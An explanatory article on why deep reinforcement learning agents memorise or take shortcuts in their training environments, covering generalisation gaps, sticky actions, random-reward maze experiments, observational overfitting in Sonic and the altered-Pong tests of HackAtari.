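# Why deep reinforcement learning agents memorise their training environments

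## How agents are trained and tested

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to collect reward by trial and error. The program is called the agent, and whatever it acts in, such as a video game, a maze or a simulated robot, is called the environment. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network chooses the agent's actions. OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening chapter of an introductory course, lists Go, Dota and Atari games played from raw pixels among the method's successes.

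Deep reinforcement learning agents often master their training environment but do badly after a small change to it. In *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*, Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018) trained DQN, a standard agent for Atari games, on the default version of Space Invaders. They then tested it on a version in which the protective shields slide from side to side, where it averaged 259 points. A DQN agent trained from the start with sliding shields averaged 754.

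There are two common explanations for why agents memorise their training environments. One is that training settles on shortcuts because a narrow rule is the easiest to fit. The other, which François Chollet put forward in 2019, is that a deep network works much like a locality-sensitive hash table, which answers a new query by looking up similar items it already stores. Judging either explanation requires some knowledge of what training rewards and what a test score measures.

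### A five-by-five world

A small invented world, a grid of five rows and five columns, is enough to define the terms. The agent starts somewhere in the left-hand column, and five wall squares stand in the three middle columns. During training, a coin is always in the middle square of the right-hand column.

At each step the agent receives an observation, here a picture of the whole grid, and picks an action (up, down, left or right). If it moves into a wall, it stays where it is. The environment then returns a reward of 1 for reaching the coin and 0 otherwise. An episode runs from the start until the agent reaches the coin or has made twenty moves, and the return is the sum of the episode's rewards. Most methods discount later rewards, multiplying a reward by a factor γ (slightly below 1) for every step of delay, so a quick route is worth more than a slow one.

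An agent's policy is the rule that turns situations into actions. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Barto defines it as a function that assigns a probability to each possible action in each state. In a deep agent, this function is a neural network, and training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output.

A value function gives the expected return from a state under a particular policy. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the policy always takes the shortest route to the coin. A square one move from the coin has value 1, a square two moves away has value 0.9, and a square three moves away has value 0.81.

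### From reward to behaviour

A policy-gradient method plays some episodes with the current policy and records the actions and the returns. It then shifts the weights in the direction that makes the recorded actions more probable, with a bigger push where the return was higher. In symbols, for one episode with return R,

change in weights ∝ R × Σ ∇ log π(a | o)

where π(a | o) is the probability the policy gave to action a on observation o, ∇ is the direction in weight space that raises this quantity fastest, and the sum runs over the steps of the episode.

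If the agent steps up and back down for no reason before reaching the coin, the update reinforces the two wasted moves as strongly as the useful ones. The wasted moves become less likely relative to the useful ones only over many episodes, because slower routes earn less. OpenAI's *Part 3*, a later chapter of the same course, describes the usual refinements, such as counting only the rewards that come after an action and subtracting the return that a value function predicted. None of them makes the update depend on why an action worked, so a move to the right that ends at the coin becomes more probable whether the network's output depended on the picture of the coin or on the position of the edge.

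According to the chapter, the training data in ordinary machine learning stay fixed while the model changes, but in reinforcement learning the current policy generates the data. The agent therefore learns nothing from parts of the grid it never enters.

Q-learning instead estimates, for each state and action, the return that will follow, and the agent then mostly picks the action with the highest estimate. After every step it moves the old estimate part of the way towards a target, made up of the reward just received plus the discounted best estimate for the next state:

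Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × (r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))

where s′ is the next state and α sets how far each update goes. In DQN a neural network produces the estimates, because an Atari game has far too many states for a table.

Bootstrapping means training a network's value estimate towards a target that includes the network's own estimate for the next state. Both value from a reward and errors in the estimates can then spread backwards one step at a time.

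In the grid, with α = 0.5, γ = 0.9 and every estimate starting at 0, the estimate for the move onto the coin rises to 0.5 the first time the agent makes it. On the next run along the same route, the target for the previous move is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, so its estimate rises to 0.225, although no reward has ever directly followed that move. If the 0.5 had been wrong, the error would have carried over into this estimate. DQN computes its targets from a second copy of the network that it updates less often, which makes learning more stable, but the targets still depend on the network's own estimates.

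Many agents in this literature have one output for the policy and another for a value estimate used to evaluate the policy's actions.

### Levels, generators and the generalisation gap

A level is one instance of an environment. In the grid, it is one arrangement of walls and one starting square. A generator is the program or probability distribution that produces levels. It usually builds each level from a random seed, so the same seed always gives the same level.

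The generator can place five walls on the grid's fifteen middle squares in 3,003 ways. In 99 of these the walls seal off the coin, which leaves 2,904 layouts if the generator discards them. With five possible starting squares, that makes 14,520 levels. An agent that trains on ten of them sees fewer than one in a thousand.

Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) describe this in general terms in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They call the seed, or the list of settings that fixes a level, the context. It can change between episodes but not within one. "Zero-shot" means that the agent gets no further training on the test levels. In Procgen, a suite of games with generated levels, researchers usually train an agent on 200 levels of a game and then test it on the full range of levels.

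The generalisation gap is the average score on the training levels minus the average score on unseen levels:

gap(π) = R(π, training levels) − R(π, unseen levels)

where R is the average return of policy π. Say the agent trained on ten grids reaches the coin in all ten, for an average of 1.00, and in 110 out of 200 fresh grids, for an average of 0.55. The gap is 0.45. A measured case comes from Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, whose agents, trained on 100 levels of the platform game CoinRun, averaged 99.45 on those levels and 66.79 on new ones, a gap of nearly 33 points.

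The gap between training and test scores can be misleading on its own. Kirk and colleagues note in their survey that a policy that moves at random does equally badly everywhere, so its gap is about zero. Ranking agents by the gap can also reverse their ranking by test score. Suppose agent A reaches the coin in 98% of its training grids and 70% of new ones, while agent B reaches it in 72% and 68%. A does slightly better on new grids, but B's training score predicts its performance there much more accurately. Whether a higher test score or a smaller gap matters more depends on the use. The survey recommends using the test score as the main measure and the gap as a supplement.

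### Unseen levels and changed environments

So far, the test levels have all come from the same generator as the training levels. In the grid, this generator moves the walls but keeps the coin in the same place. Moving the coin to the second column is a different kind of test, because no seed makes the generator produce such a level. Kirk and colleagues also distinguish between test levels from the training distribution and those from a different one.

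An agent can score perfectly on unseen levels and still fail when the coin is moved. Suppose a policy steers round walls to the middle of the right-hand edge and ignores the coin's picture. It collects the coin on all 14,520 levels, so its score on unseen levels is perfect and its generalisation gap is zero. If the coin is moved to the second column, the policy still goes to the same square, which is now empty, and picks up the coin only if it happens to lie on the way.

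Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) ran this experiment on a larger scale in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, and the grid is modelled on theirs. They trained agents on generated platform levels where the coin was always at the far right, then placed it at random. The agents still avoided obstacles competently, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. Testing on extra seeds from the original generator, however many, would not have exposed this fault.

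An agent may score poorly in a changed environment simply because the change made the task harder. To check for this, Farebrother and colleagues compared transferred agents with agents trained directly on the changed game. In a version of the road-crossing game Freeway with faster, denser traffic and a harsher penalty for collisions, the transferred agent scored 0.1, but an agent trained on that version scored 0.0, so the game's difficulty can explain the low score. On Space Invaders, direct training reached 754, so difficulty does not explain the transferred agent's poor result.

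Researchers can also test agents on variants of a game that are easier than the original or barely different from it. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) created such variants by editing the memory of running Atari games. For example, they stopped the cars in Freeway and moved the shields in Space Invaders one or three pixels to the right. Across 17 games, every type of agent they ran scored lower overall on the variants than on the originals. They also recruited 128 people, gave each of them 10 to 15 minutes of practice on one game, and found that people kept up their scores on many of the variants. Extra difficulty is therefore a poor explanation for the agents' lower scores. Blüml and colleagues attribute the drop to shortcuts, but an agent that relies on looking up similar stored situations might also fail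 when the cars stop moving, and the drop in score alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Why the problem stayed hidden

In supervised learning, where a model learns from labelled examples, researchers routinely test the model on a separate set of examples. A model that had only memorised its training examples would score poorly on that set. Reinforcement learning researchers had no such routine, and for years they scored agents in the same games the agents had trained on.

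The Atari benchmark tested agents on the same games they had trained on. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) divided its games into a training set of five and a test set of fifty, but this split was for tuning settings of the learning algorithm, such as the learning rate. On every game, including the fifty, an agent played 5,000 episodes to learn and then 500 more for its score. This design was sound for testing whether one algorithm could learn many games, but it didn't test whether a trained agent could cope with a game or level it hadn't trained on.

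Tradition also favoured scoring agents on their training performance. Much of the field pictured an agent that never stops learning, so the natural measure was how well it performed while learning. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, recommended averaging scores over the last episodes of training, with no separate evaluation phase. *ToyBox* (2018), which describes a set of modifiable Atari-style games, contains the blunter defence that fitting an agent closely to its training environment is reasonable if it will only ever run there. That is true, but it is a mistake to take the resulting score as evidence of a general skill.

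The early Atari benchmark started every game from the same state and gave the same outcome for the same actions, so an agent could earn a high score by memorising a fixed sequence of button presses. To prevent this, Machado and colleagues introduced a 25% chance at each step that the game repeats the agent's previous action. This randomness exposes agents that rely on a fixed sequence, but it is much less effective at detecting neural networks that have overfitted to particular levels. *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues, 2018) reports that agents that failed on unseen mazes still scored highly on their training mazes under the same randomness.

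Zhang and colleagues also found that agents with the same training score can perform very differently on new levels. They trained agents on 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 levels of a simple maze in which the highest possible reward was 2.1. Their best agents with convolutional networks (a type common in image recognition) reached 2.1 on the training levels in all four conditions, so the usual table of training scores would not have distinguished them. On unseen levels, they averaged −0.1, 1.2, 2.0 and 2.1 respectively.

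When the training and test levels are identical, the generalisation gap is zero by definition, so testing cannot show any benefit from reducing overfitting. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that this explains why reinforcement learning researchers so seldom used regularisation, the family of techniques that supervised learning relies on to discourage overfitting.

Zhang and colleagues credit Shimon Whiteson and colleagues with proposing in 2011 that agents be trained and tested in different environments. In 2025, Blüml and colleagues still described training and evaluation in identical environments as typical of the field's traditional benchmarks.

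## What counts as memorising, and how it is detected

A training score is not enough to determine how an agent achieved it. In the five-by-five grid, four quite different policies can collect the coin every time, but only two of them have memorised anything. Between 2017 and 2019, researchers devised several tests to distinguish such policies. The results describe DQN and other agents of that period, not current ones.

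### Four policies with the same score

Suppose training uses a single level. The agent starts in the middle of the left-hand column, opposite the coin. Three walls fill the row between them, and the other two are at the top and bottom of the central column. One shortest route takes six moves: up, right four times, then down.

The following policies all take this route and all score 1.00:

- The script plays the six moves in order and ignores the picture.
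- The table holds one action for every picture the level can produce. The agent can stand on 19 squares besides the coin's, so there are 19 entries.
- The edge rule steers round the walls to the middle of the right-hand edge, whether or not the coin is there.
- The coin rule steers round the walls to the coin, wherever it is.

A small change to the game shows the difference between the script and the table. Suppose the game repeats the agent's first move in place of its second, so that the agent goes up twice. An agent following the script runs into the wall at the top of the central column and finishes three columns short of the coin. An agent using the table recovers, because the table has an entry for the corner where the repeated move leaves it. The table fails when the walls are new, because none of its 19 pictures comes up again.

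| Policy | 25% chance of a repeat at each move | New walls and starting square | Coin moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script | succeeds in 56% of episodes | succeeds on 11% of levels | usually fails |
| Table | nearly always succeeds | has no entry | has no entry |
| Edge rule | nearly always succeeds | succeeds | usually fails |
| Coin rule | nearly always succeeds | succeeds | succeeds |

Because the script is short, it often works even when moves are repeated. A repeat does harm only at the two moves that differ from the move before, so the script's chance of success is 0.75 × 0.75, or about 56%. It solves 11% of new levels by luck, since the same six moves happen to work on 1,584 of the 14,520 levels. A score above zero on unseen levels is therefore weak evidence that an agent has learned anything general.

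The script and the table memorise, because their success depends on details of the training level and does not carry over to other levels. The edge rule described earlier is a shortcut but does not memorise, because it works on every level the generator can produce. A trained network may combine these policies. Unlike the table, it outputs an action for every picture, including pictures unlike anything in its training.

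Researchers define memorisation differently. Machado and colleagues contrast open-loop behaviour, which plays out a sequence whatever happens, with closed-loop behaviour, which responds to the current situation. The table is closed-loop, so in their terms only the script is a memoriser. *First return, then explore* (2020), a paper on an exploration method called Go-Explore, is broader, listing both fixed action sequences and memorised pairings of states with actions as ways to score highly in a deterministic game. Zhang, Ballas and Pineau (2018), in *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, link memorisation with learning spurious patterns that do not generalise, which could also include the edge rule. Saying that an agent "memorised its environment" can thus mean at least three things, and a test for one may be useless for another.

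Memorising is not always a fault. Zhang and colleagues, in their study of overfitting in mazes, compare memorising to muscle memory, which lets people act quickly without thinking through each movement. Their example is a bicycle with reversed steering, which an experienced cyclist may need months to learn to ride.

### Replaying a fixed sequence

The clearest case of a script is an algorithm called the Brute, which some of the researchers behind the Atari benchmark built to exploit the games' determinism. It keeps a tree of every sequence of actions and observations it has encountered. In a deterministic game, trying an action once after a given sequence is enough to learn its result. The Brute follows the best path found so far and occasionally makes a random move to look for a better one. According to Machado and colleagues, it beat the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games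 in a 2015 evaluation.

They compared the Brute with DQN on five games, first in the deterministic version and then with the 25% chance of a repeated action, which they call sticky actions. Each agent played 50 million frames, and its score is the average over its last 100 episodes.

| Game | The Brute, deterministic | The Brute, sticky actions | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
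| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

With sticky actions, the Brute lost most of its score in every game, while DQN's score barely changed. Both agents were trained and evaluated with sticky actions, so the result shows that the Brute cannot find a good action sequence when actions repeat at random. It does not measure how much score a sequence learned without sticky actions would lose if they were added afterwards.

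Machado and colleagues preferred sticky actions to several other kinds of randomness. Starting each episode with a random number of idle moves leaves the rest of the game deterministic, so methods like Brute still do well, and in Freeway the idle moves have no effect at all. Starting from positions that human players reached has the same weakness. Replacing the agent's action with a random one can be too harsh because in Q\*bert, where the player hops around a pyramid, a single wrong hop can cost a life. With sticky actions, an agent can guard against this by choosing to stay still before it reaches the edge.

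DQN's steady scores rule out a memorised script of actions but not a memorised table of situations and responses, because a repeated action usually leaves the agent in a situation close to one it has already met. Later results also leave a table possible. *Dopamine* (2018), which describes a software framework for these experiments, reports that sticky actions usually lowered the scores of DQN and of Rainbow, a stronger successor, but left Rainbow ahead. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) describes an agent that still beat the human baseline when trained and tested with sticky actions, though its mean scores were slightly lower. The paper attributes the drop to a component that predicts the agent's actions, because the repeated actions gave it wrong labels.

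*Frog Soup* (2025) describes a search program that copied the deterministic game Frogger at every frame and tried each of the five available actions. The researchers learned only later that the Brute worked in much the same way. Reaching a score of 9 took at least 1,320 additional simulated steps and 23 minutes, and the search for a score of 10 ran out of memory. The paper repeats only the search half of the original experiment, and relies on Machado and colleagues for the claim that action sequences found this way fail once randomness is added.

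### Mazes with random rewards

Zhang and colleagues measured how much a network can memorise by leaving it nothing else to learn. Each of their mazes holds two objects worth +1, two worth −1, and one worth 0.1 that ends the episode, so the maximum score is 2.1. The simplest maze is an empty room of 9 × 9 squares, and the two harder types have 13 × 13 rooms with scattered blocks or tunnels.

In the random version, each object's reward changes sign with probability p. The level's seed determines which signs change, so the rewards in a given level are the same every time. At p = 0.5, an object's appearance doesn't predict whether its reward is positive or negative, and an agent can score well only by recognising the level and remembering which objects give positive rewards there.

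Zhang and colleagues found that convolutional networks could do this for many levels. In the empty room with p = 0.5, their best agents averaged 2.1 on 10 and on 100 training levels, 2.0 on 1,000 and 1.2 on 10,000. A thousand levels contain about 4,000 random signs for the objects worth a point each. On unseen mazes with ordinary rewards, none of these agents averaged above −0.1.

The experiment proves that the network can memorise, but not that it does so when the rewards are ordinary, because random rewards leave no general rule to find. In the main experiment, agents trained on 10,000 mazes with ordinary rewards did as well on unseen mazes as on their training mazes.

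Their comparison of network types shows especially clearly that a network able to memorise does not necessarily rely on memorising. A larger convolutional network memorised better, averaging 1.6 on 10,000 levels with random rewards, while a fully connected network, in which each unit takes input from the whole picture, averaged 1.3. The convolutional network also generalised better, averaging 2.1 on unseen mazes after training on 10,000 ordinary levels, compared with 1.9 for the fully connected one. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because the convolutional network fits the task better. It applies the same filters across the whole picture, which suits a game where an object is worth the same wherever it stands.

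When rewards are partly random, agents fit both a rule and its exceptions. With p = 0.2, most objects keep their usual value. Agents trained on 100 such levels averaged 2.1 on those levels and 0.9 on unseen ones. Agents trained on 10,000 levels averaged 1.6 and 1.5, as expected if they had learned the usual values but could no longer fit most of the exceptions.

Zhang, Ballas and Pineau ran a related test on control tasks such as Cartpole, in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. They divided the possible states into three regions and, with a set probability, multiplied the reward in each region by a random number between −1 and 1 that depended on the starting state. An agent trained from one seed learned the random reward, but an agent trained from 100 seeds followed the true reward as long as any true signal remained. They acknowledge that Cartpole weakens this design because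 it rewards an agent for keeping the episode going. A policy that finds any positive reward, even a random one, therefore also tends to do well on the original task.

### Randomness as a cure and as a test

Many researchers had hoped randomness would prevent memorising, or at least expose it. Zhang and colleagues tried sticky actions and random starting squares for both purposes.

Neither random starts nor sticky actions did much to prevent memorisation. Agents trained with random starts scored a little better on unseen mazes, but in the empty room they still fitted random rewards almost perfectly. Sticky actions gave similar results, alone or combined with random starts. In the room with blocks, the combination made it harder for agents to fit large numbers of random levels, but they still overfitted seriously.

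Zhang and colleagues tested for memorisation by adding randomness only while scoring agents on their own training levels. As noted earlier, sticky actions did not expose the overfitted agents. In the empty room, random starts did not expose them either, and raising the chance of a repeat to 99% lowered the scores only slightly. In this version of sticky actions, a repeat carries out the action the agent chose one step earlier. The agent therefore mostly acts one step late, which does little harm because neighbouring squares often call for similar moves. In another version, a repeat carries out the action the game last executed. At 99%, this ruined the scores of every agent, including those that did well on unseen mazes, so it could not distinguish them from the overfitted agents either.

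Recordings of individual episodes help explain the high scores. One agent, trained on only ten tunnel mazes, solved a training maze efficiently from its usual starting square. With sticky actions, it corrected its position after each slip and still collected the full reward, apart from small penalties for bumping into walls. When it started from a distant square in the same maze, it stayed in one corner for all 200 steps and scored −1.34. Zhang and colleagues describe its policy as a "soft" lookup table, meaning that the stored responses also work in slightly altered situations.

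A second agent had trained on 1,000 mazes with random rewards. It must have memorised which objects gave rewards, since it had no other way to identify them. Yet it easily found its way from an unfamiliar starting square and collected the right objects. The same network had therefore learned a general way of moving through mazes and memorised the rewards, and random starts revealed neither the memorisation nor the overfitting. The paper states that the recordings are hand-picked, and it bases its conclusions on the average scores.

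A sharp drop in score under random starts or sticky actions is good evidence that an agent depends on familiar situations, but a steady score is poor evidence that it doesn't. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend separate test levels even for environments that are already random.

### Training on a single level

Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues (2018), in *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation*, tested agents on levels they had never seen. One of the games is a simplified version of the dungeons in The Legend of Zelda, in which the player fetches a key and leaves through a door while avoiding or killing enemies. It has five human-designed levels. The researchers trained agents on one of these levels for 60 million steps, repeated the training four times and ran each trained agent 30 times on every test level or set of levels.

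Agents that trained on the first level averaged 6.97 out of 8.00 there. On the other four levels they averaged −0.45, −0.53, 0.07 and −0.58. An agent that pressed buttons at random averaged 0.17, −0.11, −0.07 and 0.18, so the trained agents did worse than random play on three of the four. Agents that trained on the last level averaged 5.93 out of 8.00 there and did worse than random play on two of the other four.

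Agents that trained on the first four levels together averaged between 6.95 and 8.17 on those levels, so the unfamiliar levels were not simply too hard. The single-level agents' failure on new levels must come from what they had learned, and a score below random play suggests that their habits made them play worse.

The scores don't show which habits the agents learned. Justesen and colleagues conclude that agents trained this way "merely memorize certain action sequences", which means they follow a script. But an agent would also fail on a new level if it relied on a lookup table, or on a crude rule such as heading for the corner where the key used to be. When an agent trains on one level, every fixed feature of that level predicts reward perfectly. Researchers would have to change one feature at a time to separate these possibilities.

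### An extra pellet in Ms. Pac-Man

In *Towards Better Interpretability in Deep Q-Networks*, Annasamy and Sycara (2019) made one small change to a familiar game. They built a version of DQN that is easier to inspect. For each action, the network stores 20 learned patterns, each tied to a fixed value for the expected return. It estimates an action's value by comparing the current situation with these patterns. A second part of the network can turn a stored pattern back into an image.

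In Ms. Pac-Man, the images showed yellow blobs in many places. Annasamy and Sycara suspected that the network had memorised positions of Pac-Man and chose its action by matching them. To check this, they placed an extra pellet next to a path the agent had followed in training. The agent passed it by and made its usual moves. In Space Invaders, the agent usually shot from the far left, which cleared a triangular formation of ships. When Annasamy and Sycara turned the triangle upside down, the agent tried the same approach and failed to clear the ships.

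Both cases fit the memorising explanation, but the evidence is weak. The researchers picked the examples by hand after watching the agent and report no success rate over many altered games. The network also works by matching situations to stored patterns, so its behaviour may reveal little about an ordinary DQN. The agent's route past the pellet has other explanations too, such as a general rule that undervalues single pellets.

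Annasamy and Sycara checked whether the network chose actions by matching the configurations pictured in the images. If it did, comparing the game screen directly with the images should lead to the same choices. In Ms. Pac-Man the two methods agreed at most 31% of the time, against about 11% for random choice among nine actions. They write that agreement of 80–90% would have suggested memorised configurations. They offer poor image reconstruction as one explanation for the gap, but the result does not settle whether the network memorised configurations.

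### States the agent would not reach by itself

A more systematic approach is to sort test situations by whether the agent could have met them in training. Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, divide a game's states into three groups. On-policy states are those the agent reaches by following its own policy. Off-policy states are those it could reach by acting differently. Unreachable states are valid under the game's rules, but no sequence of actions leads to them from the usual start. Good performance counts as repetition in on-policy states, interpolation in off-policy states and extrapolation in unreachable states.

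In the single-level grid, the six squares on the route before the coin are on-policy, and the other 13 are off-policy. A grid with one wall missing is unreachable. The table does perfectly on all 19 squares, so only the test with the missing wall shows that it has memorised. Witty and colleagues make the same argument about an agent that stores a separate value for every state. With enough exploration, it would pass any test of repetition or interpolation, yet few people would say that it generalises.

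Their experiments used Amidar, an Atari game in which the player walks along line segments on a board to fill them in while avoiding five enemies. They wrote a copy of the game that lets researchers change individual features, and trained a strong variant of DQN on it. To reach off-policy states, they started the agent from positions in human games or in other agents' games, or made it take 10 or 20 random actions partway through a game. To create unreachable states, they removed or shifted enemies, added a line segment, filled in up to four segments beforehand, or moved the player's starting position.

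The agent did worst with segments already filled in and with a new starting position. It mostly stood still and often died without completing a segment. In one example, filling in one segment cut its reward to about a tenth, even though this brought the agent closer to finishing the board.

Like Farebrother and colleagues, Witty and colleagues trained new agents directly on each changed version to check whether it was harder than the original. These agents reached 77% of the original score with filled segments and 90% with a random starting position, so difficulty does not explain the collapse in either case. With enemies removed, the directly trained agent reached only 14%, so a poor score in that version is not a sign of memorising.

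The network's value estimates failed along with its actions. In ordinary games their errors were small and evenly spread around zero, but in off-policy and unreachable states the estimates were consistently higher than the reward the agent collected. Witty and colleagues also compared the network's last-layer activations in test and training states, and found that the agent performed worst in test states whose activations were furthest from any seen in training. An agent that acts by looking up similar cases could show this pattern, but so could one whose learned features don't suit the new board.

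Starting each training episode with 50 random actions nearly doubled the score from human positions and in all the unreachable states. The agent therefore failed partly because it had seen so little of the game. The study covers one game and one family of agents, but Blüml and colleagues have since run this kind of test on altered versions of 17 Atari games.

*How Many Exposures Does a World Model Need?* (2026) separates familiar from unfamiliar cases within a single system. The system, WARC, predicts what will happen next in a game but does not choose actions, so the test does not replicate the agent studies. WARC learns from one recording of a game and then predicts what happens in other recordings without further updates. A prediction counts as seen if the first recording showed the same key acting at the same place, or a click on the same object in the same square.

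A model that only memorised would improve only on cases it had seen. After ten to nineteen exposures to a game mechanic, WARC's accuracy on unseen cases had risen to about 80% for key presses and 70% for clicks. In the game's second level, which the first recording had not reached, accuracy for clicks was only about 40%. Seen key presses also remained easier than unseen ones, so WARC had learned something general but also kept some details of the recording.

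## Shortcuts: rules that work only in the training environments

Testing on separate levels can reveal that an agent has memorised its training levels, but not that it has learned the edge rule from the five-by-five grid, which fails only when the coin moves. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues call such a rule a shortcut in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020). Most of their examples come from image recognition. One network seemed to detect pneumonia in X-rays but had learned to recognise which hospital took them, for instance from a metal token in the image. It did much worse on X-rays from hospitals outside its training data.

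### How shortcuts differ from other overfitting

Geirhos and colleagues classify decision rules by the data on which they succeed. A rule that relies on what they call overfitting features succeeds on the training data but fails on new examples from the same source. A shortcut succeeds on both but fails on data that differ systematically from the training data. The intended solution succeeds on all three.

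"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" describes a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network classified new pictures of this kind correctly, but it did no better than guessing once the shapes could appear anywhere, because it had learned to classify them by position. Counting white pixels would also have worked on the original kind of picture, since the moons were smaller than the stars. Rules based on shape, position or pixel count all give the same answers on those pictures, so testing on them couldn't have shown which rule the network had learned.

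Shortcuts differ from memorised noise because they can be broad and simple. The networks that memorised randomly flipped rewards in mazes learned details that followed no rule, so those details could not help in a new maze. Storing single levels has the same weakness. The edge rule covers all 14,520 levels of the grid, and an agent that follows it has learned the useful skill of getting round walls it has never seen, with only its choice of destination depending on the wrong feature.

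Researchers who study agents often use "shortcut" more broadly, for any rule that earns reward in the training environments through a feature that stops predicting reward elsewhere, whether in a new level of the same game or in a changed game. Even Geirhos and colleagues do not strictly separate shortcuts from memorisation. They compare shortcut learning to a student who learns a history book by rote and does well in a multiple-choice exam, although rote learning is closer to storing examples.

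### Features that hold in one level only

A game screen mixes features that matter in every level with features that belong to one level. Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, write the mixture as

observation = h(f(s), g_θ(s))

where s is the underlying state of the game, such as the positions of the player and the enemies, and θ identifies the level. The function f produces the features that mean the same thing everywhere. The function g_θ produces those that depend on the level, such as backgrounds and textures, and h combines the two into the picture the agent receives. The rules of the game and its rewards do not depend on θ, so a policy that used only f would score equally well on every level. Observational overfitting is their term for what happens when a policy comes to depend on g_θ as well.

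A toy case shows why a training score cannot reveal this dependence. Let s be a number that gives the correct steering, positive for right and negative for left. The agent sees two numbers, x and y. In every level x equals s. In the training level y also equals s, but in a second level y equals −s. The agent steers by

action = α × x + (1 − α) × y

In the training level, the action equals s whatever α is, so every value of α earns the same reward. In the second level, the action is (2α − 1) × s, so an agent with α = 1 steers correctly, one with α = 0.5 doesn't steer, and one with α = 0 steers the wrong way. Training on both levels would leave α = 1 as the only solution.

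Song and colleagues analyse a larger version of this problem, a standard linear control task in which the agent sees 100 numbers that mean the same in every level and, by default, 1,000 that depend on the level. With one training level, many policies are again equally good. Song and colleagues prove that in a one-step version of the task, gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of weights used in training, cannot remove the level-specific part of the policy, so a generalisation gap must remain. In experiments on the full task, the gap grew roughly with the square root of the number of level-specific inputs.

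### The scoreboard in Sonic

The same researchers found a case in a real game, Sonic the Hedgehog, where the player runs from left to right through a scrolling landscape. They trained agents on 47 levels, rewarding horizontal progress, and tested them on 11 new ones. Saliency maps, which mark the pixels to which a network's output is most sensitive, highlighted the timer and scoreboard in the top left corner, as well as clouds and background textures. All of these change as Sonic advances, because the timer keeps running and the background scrolls backwards.

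A saliency map shows which features an agent is sensitive to, but not whether it could manage without a feature or with that feature alone. Song and colleagues therefore trained an agent that saw only the scoreboard. It still reached a reward of 5,000 on the training levels, the same reward to which they trained the ordinary agents. Because it couldn't see the platforms or enemies, it must have chosen its actions largely by the clock, much like the script in the five-by-five grid.

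They then did the reverse and covered the scoreboard with a black rectangle during training. Average reward on the new levels rose for both networks they tried.

| Network | Scoreboard visible | Scoreboard blacked out |
|---|---|---|
| NatureCNN, a small convolutional network | 1,052 | 1,141 |
| IMPALA, a deeper convolutional network | 1,130 | 1,250 |

The standard deviation between training runs was 40, so the gains of 89 and 120 are unlikely to be chance. But they are small compared with the gap between 5,000 on the training levels and about 1,200 on the new ones. Even allowing for differences in how these figures were obtained, the scoreboard explains only a small part of the agents' poor performance on new levels. The rest could come from the clouds and textures, unfamiliar obstacles, or memorised stretches of the training levels.

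Relying on the scoreboard is a shortcut only in the wider sense, because the rule already fails on new levels of the same game. A policy that times its actions by the clock depends on the layout of the levels where it learned that timing, so it is also a form of memorisation.

### Why easier games make better tests

A lower score on a harder game is difficult to interpret, because a competent player might also do worse. Farebrother and colleagues addressed this by training a new agent on each changed game, which takes a full training run every time. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, the study of altered Atari games described earlier, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues mostly avoid the problem by making the games easier. They call their collection of altered games HackAtari.

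If a policy depends only on what matters for the task, removing an obstacle should leave its score the same or better, because it can already handle everything that remains. A large drop means that the policy depended on something else that the change disturbed. That could be a shortcut, but the agent may instead have needed the whole screen to look familiar, and even an easier game produces screens that never occurred in training.

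### The opponent's paddle in Pong

Pong is the best-known case in HackAtari. Each player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. The computer opponent normally keeps its paddle roughly level with the ball, so the paddle's height is a good guide to the ball's height. An agent can therefore position its own paddle according to the opponent's.

In the altered version, which the researchers call "lazy enemy", the opponent stands still after returning the ball. This makes the opponent easier to beat and doesn't change how the ball moves. The change should not hurt an agent that tracks the ball, but one that tracks the opponent has no movement to follow while the ball is coming towards it.

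The scores below are the agent's points minus the opponent's. A score of 19 means a win of about 21 to 2, and a score of −15 means a loss of about 6 to 21.

| Agent | What it receives | Original Pong | Opponent stands still |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | Screen pixels | 19 | −15 |
| PPO | Screen pixels | 18 | −15 |
| IMPALA | Screen pixels | 9 | 6 |
| Semantic Vector | Properties of the objects on screen | 19 | −20 |
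| SCoBots | Relations between the objects on screen | 16 | 17 |

PPO is a widely used policy-gradient method. IMPALA, which gave the deeper Sonic network its name, was designed for training on many copies of a game at once. Two of the three agents that learned from pixels went from near-perfect play to heavy defeat against a weaker opponent. IMPALA lost only three points, though it played much worse to begin with. Agents that learn from pixels evidently do not all depend on the opponent's paddle to the same degree.

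The researchers gave both object-based agents information about objects, so neither had to find a ball and two paddles among thousands of pixels. One was the only agent in the table to improve, and the other suffered the worst collapse. Knowing the objects is therefore not enough to prevent the shortcut. It may even make the shortcut easier to learn, since the agent receives the opponent's vertical position directly as one of a handful of inputs. SCoBots held steady in Pong, but across the whole collection every type of agent lost score overall.

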